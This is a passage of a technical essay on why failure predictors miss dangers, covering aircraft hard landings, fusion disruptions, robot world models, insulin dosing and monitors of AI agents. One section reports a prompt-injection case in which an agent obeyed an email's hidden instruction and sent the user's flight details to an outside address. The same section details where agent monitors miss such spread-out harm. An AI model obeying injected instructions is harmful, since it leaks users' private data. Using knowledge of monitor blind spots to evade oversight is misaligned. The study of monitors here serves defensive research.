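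Crews would also hear the alarm on more than a quarter of their approaches. Campbell and colleagues report that only about 3% of approaches that already break an airline's rules end in a go-around, partly because pilots find the rules too complex or restrictive. Pilots would probably be no more likely to follow an alarm that is wrong 97 times in 100. At the same sensitivity, the predictor would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its alarms to be right.

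The assumed 1% is roughly realistic. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, found 282 hard landings in 37,929 Airbus A320 flights, or 0.74%. At that base rate, 2.4% of the alarms would be correct. They counted landings of 1.5 g or more as hard, which is a fairly low threshold compared with the limits of 1.75 g for the Boeing 787 and 2.6 g for the A319. A higher threshold makes hard landings rarer, which lowers the share of correct alarms further unless those landings are also easier to predict.

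Published test results can hide this problem. Xu and colleagues kept all 282 hard landings but only 422 of the other landings, so hard landings made up 40% of their sample. This suited their aim of explaining hard landings afterwards with the help of a language model. But a predictor with the sensitivity and specificity of *E-Pilots* would be right in 69% of its alarms on a sample like that, compared with 2.4% across the airline's flights.

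Their window also runs from 30 seconds before touchdown to touchdown, so it includes the flare. Their features include how sharply the pilot changed the pitch command below 20 feet and how the throttle moved in the last second. Good accuracy with such a window is useful for training pilots, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have warned the crew in time.

Each of the 15 missed landings in the table began in a state that the network treated as safe. Some may have involved a bad control movement in the last seconds, as at Munich. In others, a better network might have found a warning sign in the same data. A sensitivity of 85% is compatible with any mixture of the two.

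Cranfield University, a partner in the project behind *E-Pilots*, describes a second algorithm that monitors the crew's mental state. In the tests, an experienced airline pilot flew an A320 simulator while wearing devices that recorded brain and heart activity, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. If overloaded pilots flare badly more often, such measurements could raise the estimated risk before the flare begins, but they still wouldn't show which particular flare will go wrong.

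### How much the last seconds add

Chan and colleagues measured more directly how much the last seconds contribute to touchdown force. They tried to explain the force with 13 variables, using data from 182 Boeing 787 landings by one Asian airline in 2024. They entered the variables in the order a landing unfolds, starting with the aircraft and the weather, then the flare, then the pilot's final control movements. A preliminary check left only four variables in the model.

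The results are percentages of variance explained. 0% means the model does no better than predicting the average force for every landing, and 100% means it predicts the force of every landing exactly.

| Information in the model | When it becomes available | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Peak wind and flap setting | By 30 feet | 4% |
| The same, plus descent rate at 20 feet | At 20 feet | 9% |
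| The same, plus whether the pilot pushed the stick forward | Between 50 feet and touchdown | 14% |

Only the information in the first row is available before the flare. Adding the next two rows more than triples the explained variance, but that information comes with hardly any time left to use it. Even with all of it, 86% of the variance remains unexplained.

It would be easy to conclude from this that hard landings are nearly unpredictable, but explained variance is a harsh measure for rare events. Suppose that the force and the model's prediction both follow bell curves, and that the hardest 1% of landings count as hard. Shares of 4%, 9% and 14% then correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, 0.72 and 0.77. So a model that explains only 9% of the variance would still rank a hard landing above an ordinary one almost three times in four. (Real touchdown forces have a longer upper tail than a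 bell curve, so these figures are rough.)

*E-Pilots* does better than that before the flare. Its sensitivity and specificity imply an AUROC of at least about 0.80, if its ROC curve has the usual shape. The two studies are only roughly comparable because they used different aircraft and definitions, but the gap suggests that the 787 model performs well below what the data allow.

The model has several weaknesses that could explain the gap. It is linear, so each extra knot of wind or foot per minute of descent adds the same force. It divides stick movements into forward, neutral and back. Pilots learn to pull back slightly when landing, and too much movement in either direction can cause a hard landing, so the true relationship is probably a curve. The model also uses only the peak value of several variables, and Chan and colleagues think including their timing would have improved the fit.

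Some of the unexplained variance may also be measurement error. The recorder stores values at intervals, so the true peak force can fall between two samples, and no predictor could explain the resulting error.

On the other hand, the 14% may be slightly too high. Chan and colleagues chose the four variables using the same landings on which they then measured the fit, which tends to overstate it. The standard correction just for the number of variables lowers the figure to about 12%. The sample is also small for studying rare events. The average touchdown was 1.27 g, and the hardest was 1.88 g.

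The fitted equation shows how poorly such a model handles the extremes. Leaving out the flaps, whose effect was not statistically significant, the prediction is

force = 1.14 + 0.01 × wind + 0.0001 × descent rate + 0.08 if the pilot pushed forward

with the force in g, the wind in knots and the descent rate at 20 feet in feet per minute. An aircraft descending at 800 feet per minute with a forward push has a predicted force of 1.30 g before the wind is added. To reach the limit of 1.75 g it would need a wind of about 45 knots. The published coefficients are rounded, so the exact number means little, but the model would almost never predict a hard landing.

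The forward push may not cause all of the extra force. Pilots may push forward when the aircraft isn't coming down as they want, so some of the 0.08 g could come from a flare that had already gone wrong. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.12 g.

Accident investigators have found stronger evidence in individual cases. Chan and colleagues cite an Airbus A319 that landed hard in 2011 after nose-down inputs below 25 feet, which French investigators named as a contributing factor. These late inputs resemble the one at Munich, but the windows would have looked very different. The 2011 approach had an average headwind of 37 knots, an average crosswind of 32 knots and strong turbulence, so a predictor could reasonably have raised an alarm before the flare without knowing about the later nose-down inputs.

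Late inputs can also soften a landing, so what happens after a prediction can lead to false alarms as well as missed failures. In the 787 data, some aircraft that were descending at 800 feet per minute at 20 feet touched down as softly as others that were descending at 400. Chan and colleagues think the pilots of the faster aircraft probably slowed the descent to about 150 feet per minute in the few seconds that remained. An alarm at 20 feet would have been wrong about those landings, even though the descent rate justified it.

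Chan and colleagues suggest that the pilot's skill and judgement account for much of what their model doesn't explain. The rescued landings fit that idea, but the study measured neither skill nor judgement, and the model had no variable for which pilot flew each landing. Other explanations, such as gusts in the last seconds, are also possible.

### When the aircraft's state becomes informative

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration ran three simulator experiments to find out whether airlines could safely lower the final gate from 500 feet to 300 or even 100. The experiments are also relevant to how early the aircraft's state matters and how much the pilot matters.

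*Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft* (Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, 2018) describes the first experiment. Thirty-six pilots flew more than 3,000 approaches in full flight simulators of a Boeing 747, a Boeing 737 and an Airbus A330. Each run began at 500, 300 or 100 feet, often with the aircraft too fast, too high, too far to the right or descending too quickly. The pilots had to land every time, even when they would normally have gone around.

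That rule makes the data unusually useful because even approaches that a crew would normally abandon have an outcome. A landing counted as good if the aircraft touched down between 1,000 and 2,000 feet past the start of the runway, close to the centreline, and descending at no more than 6 feet per second.

*Validation of Proposed Go-Around Criteria Under Various Environmental Conditions* (Zaal, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) reports the second experiment, in which 24 other pilots made 1,008 landings from 300 and 500 feet in different winds and visibility. The same pilots returned the next day for the third experiment, in which they could choose to land or go around.

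Campbell and colleagues then combined the data, including the aircraft's state at the lower gates for runs that had started higher up. Deviations at 100 feet moved the touchdown point by up to about 500 feet along the runway and 20 feet sideways. Deviations of similar size at 300 or 500 feet moved it by at most about 100 feet and 2 feet. Pilots mostly had time to correct deviations at the higher gates, but often not at 100 feet.

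An early deviation is weak evidence about the landing because the pilot usually corrects it. Predictions ordinarily lose accuracy over a longer horizon because small disturbances add up, but here the loss comes from the pilot's corrections. Early data are therefore less useful for predicting the landing when the pilot is more skilled.

The results for how hard the aircraft landed differ from those for where it landed. The table gives a test statistic for each deviation at each gate. Larger values are stronger evidence that the deviation affected the landing, and values above 3.8 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

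| Effect tested | 500 feet | 300 feet | 100 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high → distance along the runway | 19.1 | 0.5 | 436.9 |
| Too fast → distance along the runway | 13.4 | 6.1 | 377.6 |
| Too high → descent rate at touchdown | 14.0 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| Too fast → descent rate at touchdown | 15.5 | 15.3 | 2.7 |
| Descending quickly → descent rate at touchdown | 6.5 | 1.1 | 39.3 |

For the position of the touchdown, the evidence becomes overwhelming at 100 feet. For the descent rate at touchdown, which makes a landing hard, only the evidence for the aircraft's earlier descent rate is stronger at 100 feet than higher up. The evidence for being too high is about equally strong at every gate. Being too fast at 100 feet had a clear effect on the descent rate for one aircraft type but no clear effect overall. These statistics measure the strength of the evidence, which also depends on the number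 of runs, so they are only a rough guide to the size of each effect.

Some pilots who arrive too high or too fast use up the extra energy by floating further along the runway and landing gently, while others touch down in the right place but land harder. Campbell and colleagues suggest this choice as a reason why pilots differed. It would also explain why the aircraft's state at 100 feet predicts where it touches down better than how hard it lands, since the pilot hasn't yet chosen at that point.

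Wind is more useful for an early estimate. Zaal and colleagues found that it affected the touchdown more than the approach deviations did, and that aircraft landed harder in a crosswind. At every gate in the combined data, wind also had a larger test statistic for the descent rate at touchdown than any deviation in the table. Campbell and colleagues conclude that wind and visibility had little effect compared with the approach itself, which is hard to reconcile with those results. A steady wind is already in the data window at 500 feet, so a predictor can use it long before the flare. The simulators had turbulence but no separate gusts, which would have been late inputs.

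The combined data also give some support to the idea that pilots matter. The identity of the pilot explained about 13% of the variance in descent rate at touchdown and about 20% in how far along the runway the aircraft landed. Both figures are far below the 86% left unexplained in the 787 study, but they cover only lasting differences between pilots. They leave out variation between landings by the same pilot, which may well include the Munich push.

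Before the approach begins, an airline could in principle give a predictor data on the pilot's past landings, though pilots and their unions might object. The predictor would still have no data on the quality of the flare, because the flare hasn't happened yet.

Campbell and colleagues recommend 300 feet as the final gate, with earlier checks at 1,000 and 500 feet, where the crew may still correct a deviation and continue. At 300 feet the aircraft should be between its target speed and 10 knots above it, close to the correct path, with its engines running above idle and no terrain warning sounding. A final gate at 300 feet makes sense for a rule about unstable approaches because pilots can usually recover from one at that height but often can't at 100 feet.

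The same result is a problem for hard-landing predictors. At 300 feet, crews have plenty of time to go around, but the descent rate, the measurement most closely related to a hard landing, has almost no detectable effect on the touchdown. By 100 feet it has a clear effect, but the flare is less than five seconds away. A system that made its last estimate at 100 feet would probably catch more hard landings, though crews would have to go around at short notice.

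Pilots seem reluctant to decide late. In the third experiment, the simulator pushed the aircraft off its path or speed between 500 and 300 feet on most runs. Crews went around on 416 of 768 runs, and more than half of those go-arounds began above 300 feet, before the rules required a decision. Afterwards, 40% of the pilots were uncomfortable with a gate as low as 300 feet. However, crews went around much more often than they do on real flights, and several pilots said the artificial disturbances had made them uneasy.

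The trials probably understate the effect of surprising late inputs. In the first two experiments, the staff read out the starting conditions before each run, so the pilots knew what they had to correct. The pilots were also alert and knew they were being tested. None of the experiments tried to reproduce a sudden forward push after an ordinary approach. The 6 feet per second threshold is the upper limit for a routine landing, well below the 9 feet per second at which an A319 needs an inspection. The trials therefore show when ordinary deviations start to matter, but give only indirect evidence about the rare landings that cause damage.

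### Impurities in a fusion plasma

Late inputs can come from sources other than people. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles. The plasma can undergo a disruption, in which it suddenly cools and its electric current collapses, often within milliseconds. This can overheat the walls and put large forces on the machine. Disruption predictors use signals such as density, radiation and magnetic disturbances, and can trigger a protective system, such as one that fires frozen pellets into the plasma so that it gives off its energy more evenly.

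Many disruptions build up gradually, as when the density rises slowly towards a known limit or a magnetic disturbance grows and stops rotating. Others begin when a flake of metal comes off the wall and falls into the plasma. Heavy metals such as tungsten radiate strongly, so the flake cools the plasma and can change how the current is distributed, which can make the plasma unstable. Until the flake arrives, every signal may look normal.

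The flake is often fairly easy to detect because the radiation rises quickly once it is in the plasma, but there may be too little time left to respond. If the protective system needs 30 milliseconds and the disruption comes 20 milliseconds after the flake, an alarm triggered by the flake will always be too late, however good the model. If the disruption takes 200 milliseconds, even a simple radiation threshold might be enough.

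An overall success rate can hide this difference. For example, a hypothetical predictor gives timely alarms for 90% of gradual disruptions and 10% of those caused by metal flakes. If 80 of 100 disruptions are gradual, it catches 74. If the machine later runs with a wall that sheds more metal and only 50 of 100 are gradual, it catches 50. The predictor's success rate for each kind of disruption hasn't changed, but an engineer who saw only the totals might retrain it. Counting missed and late alarms separately for each cause would avoid that mistake.

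It would also show where to focus effort. Even without a better forecast before the flake, a protective system that needed 15 milliseconds instead of 30 could save the machine from the 20-millisecond disruptions, provided that the alarm came within 5 milliseconds of the flake. There is less room to shorten the delay in cockpits, because much of it comes from the crew's reaction time and the engines' response time.

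A wall with a damaged tile may shed metal flakes more often than a sound one. When a flake falls would still be unpredictable, but the damage is there beforehand, so a predictor with data on it could give that plasma a higher risk from the start.

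## Hidden conditions and earlier actions missing from the window

A damaged wall tile in a tokamak is a hidden condition if no signal in the observation window shows it. A simpler case is a robot that tips an opaque bottle over a plate while a camera records the scene. If the bottle is full of rice, the rice spills, but until the first grains appear, the images are the same as they would be with an empty bottle.

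If half of such bottles are full and the tilt always empties a full one, the best risk estimate from the images is 50%, although the actual risk is 100% for a full bottle and zero for an empty one. Unlike the front car's braking in the two-car example, the bottle's contents are already fixed when the predictor makes its estimate, so a different measurement could reveal the danger before the robot moves.

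### Models with no variable for the danger

Engineers have long worked with quantities they can't measure directly. In the classical approach, an engineer lists the variables that matter, such as position, speed and temperature. A program such as a Kalman filter then estimates each variable from noisy measurements and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. If the thermometer fails, the program still has a variable for temperature, and the estimate becomes more uncertain.

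Many newer robots use a learned world model instead. One network, the encoder, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network predicts how those numbers will change after a given action, and a classifier uses them to estimate whether the situation is safe. Training determines what the numbers represent. If the training data never reveal the temperature, nothing in training pushes the model to represent it, and the model can't estimate its uncertainty about a quantity it doesn't represent.

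In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied two forms of this problem on a real robot arm. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the situation is currently unsafe. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations aren't enough to predict it reliably.

### Hot wax and a bottle of rice

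Kim and colleagues created an estimation gap by having the robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C. An ordinary camera shows some of the wax melting but not its temperature, which an infrared camera measures directly. The team trained one world model on ordinary images and another on both ordinary and infrared images, using 180 runs in which a person lifted the pan by remote control.

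They then trained a safety filter for each model by applying a version of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the backward calculation described earlier, to the latent state. Without a filter, the robot left the pan on the hotplate. A good filter would make the robot lift it before the wax overheated.

The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The camera-only filter failed to lift it and prevent overheating in 17 of 20. With so few trials, the camera-only filter's true success rate could plausibly be from 4% to 39%, but it was clearly far worse than the filter with infrared.

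On average, the camera-only filter took over at a lower temperature than the filter with infrared, so it didn't fail by stepping in too late. But after taking over, it usually left the pan where it was. A simulation by the same team suggests why. In it, a vehicle starts inside a hot disc and must leave before it overheats, but ordinary images show the damage only after it has left. The camera-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the disc, where it kept heating up but no image would show the damage. The filter that also had infrared images learned to accelerate out of the disc.

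In their rice experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded 650 pouring and tilting movements, half of them with an empty bottle, and counted a spill when more than five grains were visible. One world model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the team let the robot spill the rice and then checked the risk each model had predicted for the actions that caused the spill. The camera-only model had put the risk below 20% for more than half of those action sequences, while the model with touch had done so only once.

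The hidden contents probably don't explain all of the model's error. Half the bottles in training were full, so a calibrated camera-only model should assign a risk of roughly 50% to a tilt that reliably empties a full bottle. A lower estimate could be reasonable in some cases, such as when the bottle has already tilted quite far without spilling and is therefore more likely to be empty. But Kim and colleagues describe the model as miscalibrated and too optimistic, so some of its error was avoidable even without a touch sensor.

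### Measuring what the data reveal

Kim and colleagues measure an estimation gap with mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. Let *Y* be the label, safe or unsafe, and *X* the observation. The mutual information is

*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty after it. Dividing by *H*(*Y*) gives a score between 0, when the observation reveals nothing, and 1, when it settles the label.

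In an invented example, 10% of cases are unsafe, which gives an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. A warning light is on in 20% of cases. Half of those cases are unsafe, and none of the others are. The remaining uncertainty is one bit in 20% of cases and zero in the rest, or 0.2 bits on average, so the score is (0.47 − 0.2) / 0.47, or about 0.57. Accuracy would not show that the light is useful, because predicting "unsafe" whenever it is on and predicting "safe" every time are both right in 90% of cases.

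For real images, nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty exactly, so Kim and colleagues estimate it. They train a simple classifier on the encoder's output, calibrate it on separate data, and use its average log loss as the estimate. A poor classifier makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so the method estimates a lower bound on the mutual information.

| Data | Wax: information score | Wax: accuracy | Rice: information score | Rice: accuracy |
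|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

For the wax, the two kinds of image differ by only ten points in accuracy but almost fourfold in information score. For the rice, the ordinary camera scores nearly 1 because a spill is easy to see once it has happened. This score alone would make the touch sensor seem almost useless, although the sensor greatly improved the forecasts.

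Prediction gaps therefore need a different test. Kim and colleagues give each world model three steps of real data and the robot's next actions. The model predicts 16 steps ahead without new observations, and they compare its safe and unsafe classifications with what happened.

In the wax test, the model with only an ordinary camera missed 18% of the unsafe cases, and the model that also had infrared missed 20%. But the camera-only model wrongly predicted danger in 17% of the safe cases, compared with 0.4% for the other model. In one example, the camera-only model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. This would help explain why its filter left the pan on the hotplate, since lifting seemed no safer than doing nothing.

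In the rice test, both models were right about 98% of the time. They disagreed in only about 1% of cases, and the model with touch was right in three quarters of those. The overall scores were close because most moments in a recording are easy to classify with or without touch. These scores alone therefore understate the value of the touch sensor, which made a large difference in the trials with full bottles.

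### Two remedies and their costs

A robot may need the extra sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only ordinary images but also had to reconstruct the infrared ones. With its filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The information score of the model's encoder was still only 0.15, because the training added no information to the ordinary images.

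Training with infrared seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan is safer than leaving it, which is true at any temperature, but it didn't teach the filter when to lift. The filter stepped in at about 67°C on average, compared with 71°C for the filter that had infrared while running (both converted from the infrared camera's brightness scale). Its stepping-in temperature also varied almost three times as much. As a result, the robot often interrupts the heating several degrees too early. This remedy probably works best when the same response is safe whatever the hidden condition is.

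For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the same world models but changed the alarm threshold. They ranked the 50 recorded spills by predicted risk and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest value. If new spills resemble the recorded ones, the chance that a new spill's predicted risk falls below the threshold is at most 6 in 51, or about 12%. Statisticians call this method conformal calibration. The threshold was 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. The robot stopped instead of pouring when the predicted risk was above the threshold.

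| Result over 50 trials per cell | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle, robot pours (missed failure) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle, robot stops (false alarm) | 82% | 40% |

Both models missed close to the intended share of spills, but when the bottle was empty, the camera-only robot stopped twice as often as the robot with touch, which still stopped two in five of these harmless pours. The camera-only robot poured from 14% of the full bottles and 18% of the empty ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The new threshold made it stop more often but did not help it tell full bottles from empty ones.

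### Information that the encoder drops

Sometimes a sensor records the danger, but the encoder discards it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) demonstrated this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball in a maze. They placed a block at random, which appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

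The first of three filters used the latent state of an ordinary world model, trained to predict its own next latent state. It classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. The second filter used a world model also trained on safety labels, and it classified both scenes correctly in 10% of pairs. The third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, and it classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

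Mootz and colleagues also prove that identical latent states limit a filter in the same way as identical windows. A new encoder can recover what the old one dropped, but only if the observations themselves differ. In the rice experiment, a better encoder couldn't reveal the contents of the bottle from images that were truly identical.

An overall miss rate can hide this weakness. Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters to miss about 2% of dangerous pushes, and all three met that target. But the filter using the ordinary world model missed 15% of the pushes that were dangerous only because of the block, while the filter with its own encoder missed 3%.

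The separate encoder also made the filter less cautious. It blocked 16% of the safe pushes instead of 30%, and the ball reached its goal in 72% of the runs where that was possible, up from 39%. But the ball also hit a wall more often, in 6% of runs instead of 1%. These results come from one simulated maze, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

### Insulin from an earlier dose

A condition can also be hidden because its cause lies too far back. Insulin keeps working for hours after an injection, and the part of a dose that is still working is called active insulin, or insulin on board. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* models it as insulin that passes through two compartments in turn, leaving each at a rate *k*. For a single dose *D* given *t* hours ago, the solution is

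active insulin = *D* × (1 + *kt*) × e^(−*kt*)

If *k* is 1 per hour, 74% of a dose is still active after one hour, 41% after two and 4% after five.

Suppose a patient's glucose has been steady at 120 mg/dL for the last half hour on three different evenings. One unit of insulin eventually lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. On the second and third evenings, a snack has so far balanced the insulin, but the patient has now digested it and won't eat again. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is too low and can lead to seizures or loss of consciousness.

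| Earlier doses | Active insulin now | Expected glucose later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units five hours ago | 0.08 units | 117 mg/dL |
| 2 units one hour ago | 1.47 units | 61 mg/dL |
| 2 units one hour ago and 0.5 units two hours ago | 1.67 units | 53 mg/dL |

The overlapping doses in the last row come from an example in *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes*, which also adds up the effects of separate doses. A predictor given only the last 30 minutes of glucose and insulin data gets the same input on all three evenings, although only the first is safe.

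A five-hour window would include every dose in the table. With a reading every five minutes, it would also contain 60 time steps instead of six, and the model would have to learn from examples how quickly insulin wears off.

The rule-based monitor from Zhou and colleagues doesn't need such a long window, because its estimate of active insulin sums the earlier doses. Under one of its rules, the pump shouldn't increase the dose when glucose is below target and falling and active insulin is above a limit fitted to the patient. On one of the two patient simulators, the rule-based monitor missed fewer than 1% of the dangers, while a monitor that applied medical guidelines to the glucose readings alone missed 32%. On the other simulator, the guideline monitor missed none, but it raised an alarm at 99% of the safe moments.

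The two monitors differed in more than active insulin, because the rules also check the pump's commands. Fitting the limits to data matters too. With the same rules but unfitted limits, the miss rate on the first simulator was 21%. Some simulated faults made the pump deliver too much insulin for a while. The patient could still be in danger after such a fault ended, because the extra insulin kept lowering glucose.

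Commercial pumps were slow to use this information. The 2019 review *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports that the systems then on sale predicted low glucose from sensor readings alone.

A network that carries information forward from step to step could in principle learn to track active insulin by itself. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) give an example where this didn't happen in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*. They trained two such networks on six weeks of one patient's data. One received the raw doses and meals, while the other had a fixed first layer that converted them into active insulin and unabsorbed carbohydrates.

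The two networks were almost equally accurate, with typical errors of 21.4 and 21.7 mg/dL when forecasting 30 minutes ahead. But the network with the raw data had learned that insulin *raises* glucose. Patients usually inject insulin when they eat, so the network had attributed the meal's effect to the insulin. After a dose without food, it would forecast a rise just when glucose was about to fall. The network with the fixed layer correctly predicted that insulin lowers glucose.

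Prendin and colleagues found the error with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among a model's inputs. The 2026 review *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction* warns that such explanations don't show cause and effect and can be unstable when inputs are correlated, as insulin and meals are.

Prendin and colleagues strengthened the finding with a second test, in which a program chose corrective insulin doses from each network's forecasts in simulations based on five real periods after meals. The program never suggested insulin when it used the raw-data network, even when glucose was too high. It did suggest insulin when it used the other network, and the median share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 81%. The evidence still comes from only one patient, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

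A summary variable can also be wrong. Insulin may act for two to eight hours, and *An Improved PID Algorithm* warns that setting the duration too short in a pump raises the risk of low glucose. If the software on the second evening in the table assumed that insulin faded twice as fast as it did, it would calculate 0.81 active units instead of 1.47 and predict that glucose would settle at a safe 88 mg/dL instead of 61.

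The calculation also needs the time of each dose. *Development and validation of a prediction model for insulin-associated hypoglycemia* describes a hospital predictor that couldn't account for how long insulin acts, because its data contained only daily totals.

### Harm spread over several steps

Monitors of software agents can miss harm for similar reasons. These agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web services, and a monitor reads the record of their actions. In one recorded case, a user asked an agent to read an email about a project. The email contained an instruction to look up the user's next flight and send the details to an outside address, and the agent did so. Each of these actions is ordinary on its own, and the harm becomes clear only when a monitor compares the message the agent sent with the user's original request.

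In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors handle evidence spread out like this. One monitor, MAGE, keeps a short written memory of fixed size and updates it after each step, so it must select what to keep before later steps show what matters. Their own monitor, TRACE, first condenses the entire record into 16 lists of numbers. A second network then reads both the full record and this condensed version.

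| Where the evidence lies | Missed by MAGE | Missed by TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| A few telling passages in a long, harmless text | 50% | 39% |
| An early cue and a consequence at least four turns later | 64% | 37% |
| Parts that are harmless alone but not together | 67% | 39% |

MAGE missed more cases when it had to connect distant or separate pieces of evidence, while TRACE's miss rate hardly changed. Both monitors used Qwen3-8B, a small language model from 2025. Current models would probably miss fewer cases, so the difference between the monitors is more informative than their miss rates.

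The comparison favours TRACE in one respect, because TRACE reads the whole record before condensing it, and by then it is clear which early details mattered. That works for reviewing finished tasks, but a warning about the flight details has to come before the agent sends them. Hong and colleagues leave it to future work to extend TRACE to records that are still growing.

A monitor can read the whole record and still reach the wrong verdict. TRACE classified the flight case as safe, even though all the evidence was in the record. Hong and colleagues found in their error analysis that the misses mostly involved connections between steps, such as private information moving from one tool to an outside recipient, or actions with irreversible consequences. To catch these cases, a monitor needs to track where information goes and what the user has permitted, and a longer window alone won't give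 it that ability.

In another miss, a user asked an agent to speed up an assembly line, and the agent raised the speed setting from 5 to 8. The correct label was "unsafe", because the change could damage equipment or injure workers, but the record didn't include the machine's maximum safe speed. Hong and colleagues note that safety here "depends on unobserved constraints". A monitor could look up the limit in the machine's documentation but couldn't infer it from the agent's earlier steps.

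### What more history can recover

More history helps distinguish a dangerous case from a harmless one when their earlier records differ. In the insulin example, the records differ in the time of the last dose, which a longer window, a memory or an active-insulin estimate can supply. If the records are identical, telling the cases apart requires new information.

The wax is an intermediate case. Its temperature depends on how hot it was at the start, how hot the plate is and how long the pan has been on it. A program with that information could keep a running estimate of the temperature, much as a pump does for insulin, and might not need an infrared camera. Kim and colleagues didn't test this. The estimate would be wrong if someone changed the amount of wax or the plate heated unevenly, so measuring the temperature directly would be safer.

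Earlier video or a written log can sometimes supply the missing information without a new sensor on the machine. For example, video of a closed, motionless bottle doesn't show what is inside, however long the video is, but video of someone filling the bottle does, and so does a note in a log.

An aircraft's history is less useful for finding a crack inside a part. A record of hard landings and other heavy loads can justify a higher risk estimate for every aircraft with a similar past, but it can't show which of them has the crack. Engineers still have to inspect the part or fit a sensor that responds to the damage.

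## How training data, labels and long horizons add avoidable misses

Training can't help a predictor account for a crack that no sensor registers. But predictors also miss failures when the warning signs are in the window and the model hasn't learned to use them. The brake lights in the second version of the two-car example are one such sign.

A predictor may miss failures that start from safe-looking states because its training data contains too few of them or leaves out the cases that are hardest to classify. Labels usually mark the failure itself, although the danger may have begun much earlier. Forecasts also get less accurate further into the future.

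### Too few failures to learn from

In that example, 12% of the windows that showed the lights ended in a crash. If an engineer has only 200 windows for training, and ten of them show the lights, there is a 28% chance that none of the ten ended in a crash. The model would then learn that the lights are harmless, even though the data is accurate.

Copying the failures doesn't solve this, because rebalancing adds no information. Mao and colleagues resample their training data until half the cases are unsafe, but if most of the recorded failures began with a car at the edge of the track, most of the copies will too. (Actions that never occur in the training data are a separate problem.)

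Collecting more examples of failures takes a lot of work. Mao and colleagues worked mostly with simulators, partly because recordings of real driving contain few violations. For their one physical system, a small camera-steered car, people spent five to ten hours labelling more than 10,000 images.

### What the labels mark

Suppose a car enters a bend too fast to stay on the track and slides off 90 steps later. If windows are labeled "unsafe" only when the car leaves the track within the next 60 steps, the first 30 windows in the bend are labeled "safe", even though the car can no longer avoid sliding off. A predictor that learned these labels perfectly would give no warning for the first third of the available time.

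Labels can also mark danger too early. If a driver suddenly steers off a straight road, every window in the previous 60 steps gets the label "unsafe", even those that show ordinary driving. With plenty of data this does little harm, because thousands of similar windows labelled "safe" keep the estimated risk correctly low. With little data, the network may memorise irrelevant details of the few runs that failed.

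One alternative is to predict the time until the first violation. Mao and colleagues tried this with direct predictors and got poor results, apparently because the range of possible answers was too complex to learn. Another is to label the moment when failure became unavoidable, using the backward calculation described earlier, but that calculation requires a good model of how the machine moves.

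### Forecasting further ahead

Mao and colleagues measured how misses grow with the horizon on three systems. A simulated racing car had to stay on its track, a simulated cart had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and the small physical car had to stay in the right-hand lane. The racing-car predictors had 240,000 training samples.

The team compared two designs. A direct predictor predicts safe or unsafe directly from images. A forecasting predictor uses a learned world model, like those described earlier, to compress the images and predict what comes next. A separate network, the evaluator, then classifies the predicted situation as safe or unsafe.

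The table shows miss rates for the racing car, which Mao and colleagues call "false positive rates", with F1 scores in brackets. Misses and false alarms both lower the F1 score.

| Predictor | 60 steps | 120 steps | 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, image network | 27% (88) | 39% (80) | 54% (74) |
| Direct, transformer | 25% (87) | 37% (81) | 43% (75) |
| Forecasting, recurrent network | 17% (86) | 24% (74) | 35% (74) |
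| Forecasting, transformer with a fixed set of codes | 18% (95) | 27% (89) | 36% (79) |

The recurrent forecaster missed far fewer unsafe cases than the direct image network. But its F1 score was lower at every horizon, sometimes only slightly, so it must also have raised more false alarms. Some of its advantage may therefore come from raising alarms more readily, which an engineer could also achieve by lowering the direct network's alarm threshold.

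The two transformers are a better test of whether the misses were avoidable, because both read a sequence of past images. At 60 and 120 steps, the forecasting transformer missed over a quarter fewer unsafe cases than the direct transformer. Its much higher F1 scores imply that it also raised fewer false alarms. So at least a quarter of the direct transformer's misses at those horizons came from the model, not from missing information.

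The best predictor used forecasting but also compressed its images by choosing from a fixed set of codes, so forecasting alone doesn't explain the improvement. A forecasting transformer with ordinary compression had lower F1 scores than the direct transformer. On the physical car, the recurrent forecaster missed more unsafe cases than the direct image network at 30 steps (33% against 26%) but fewer at 90 steps (37% against 43%).

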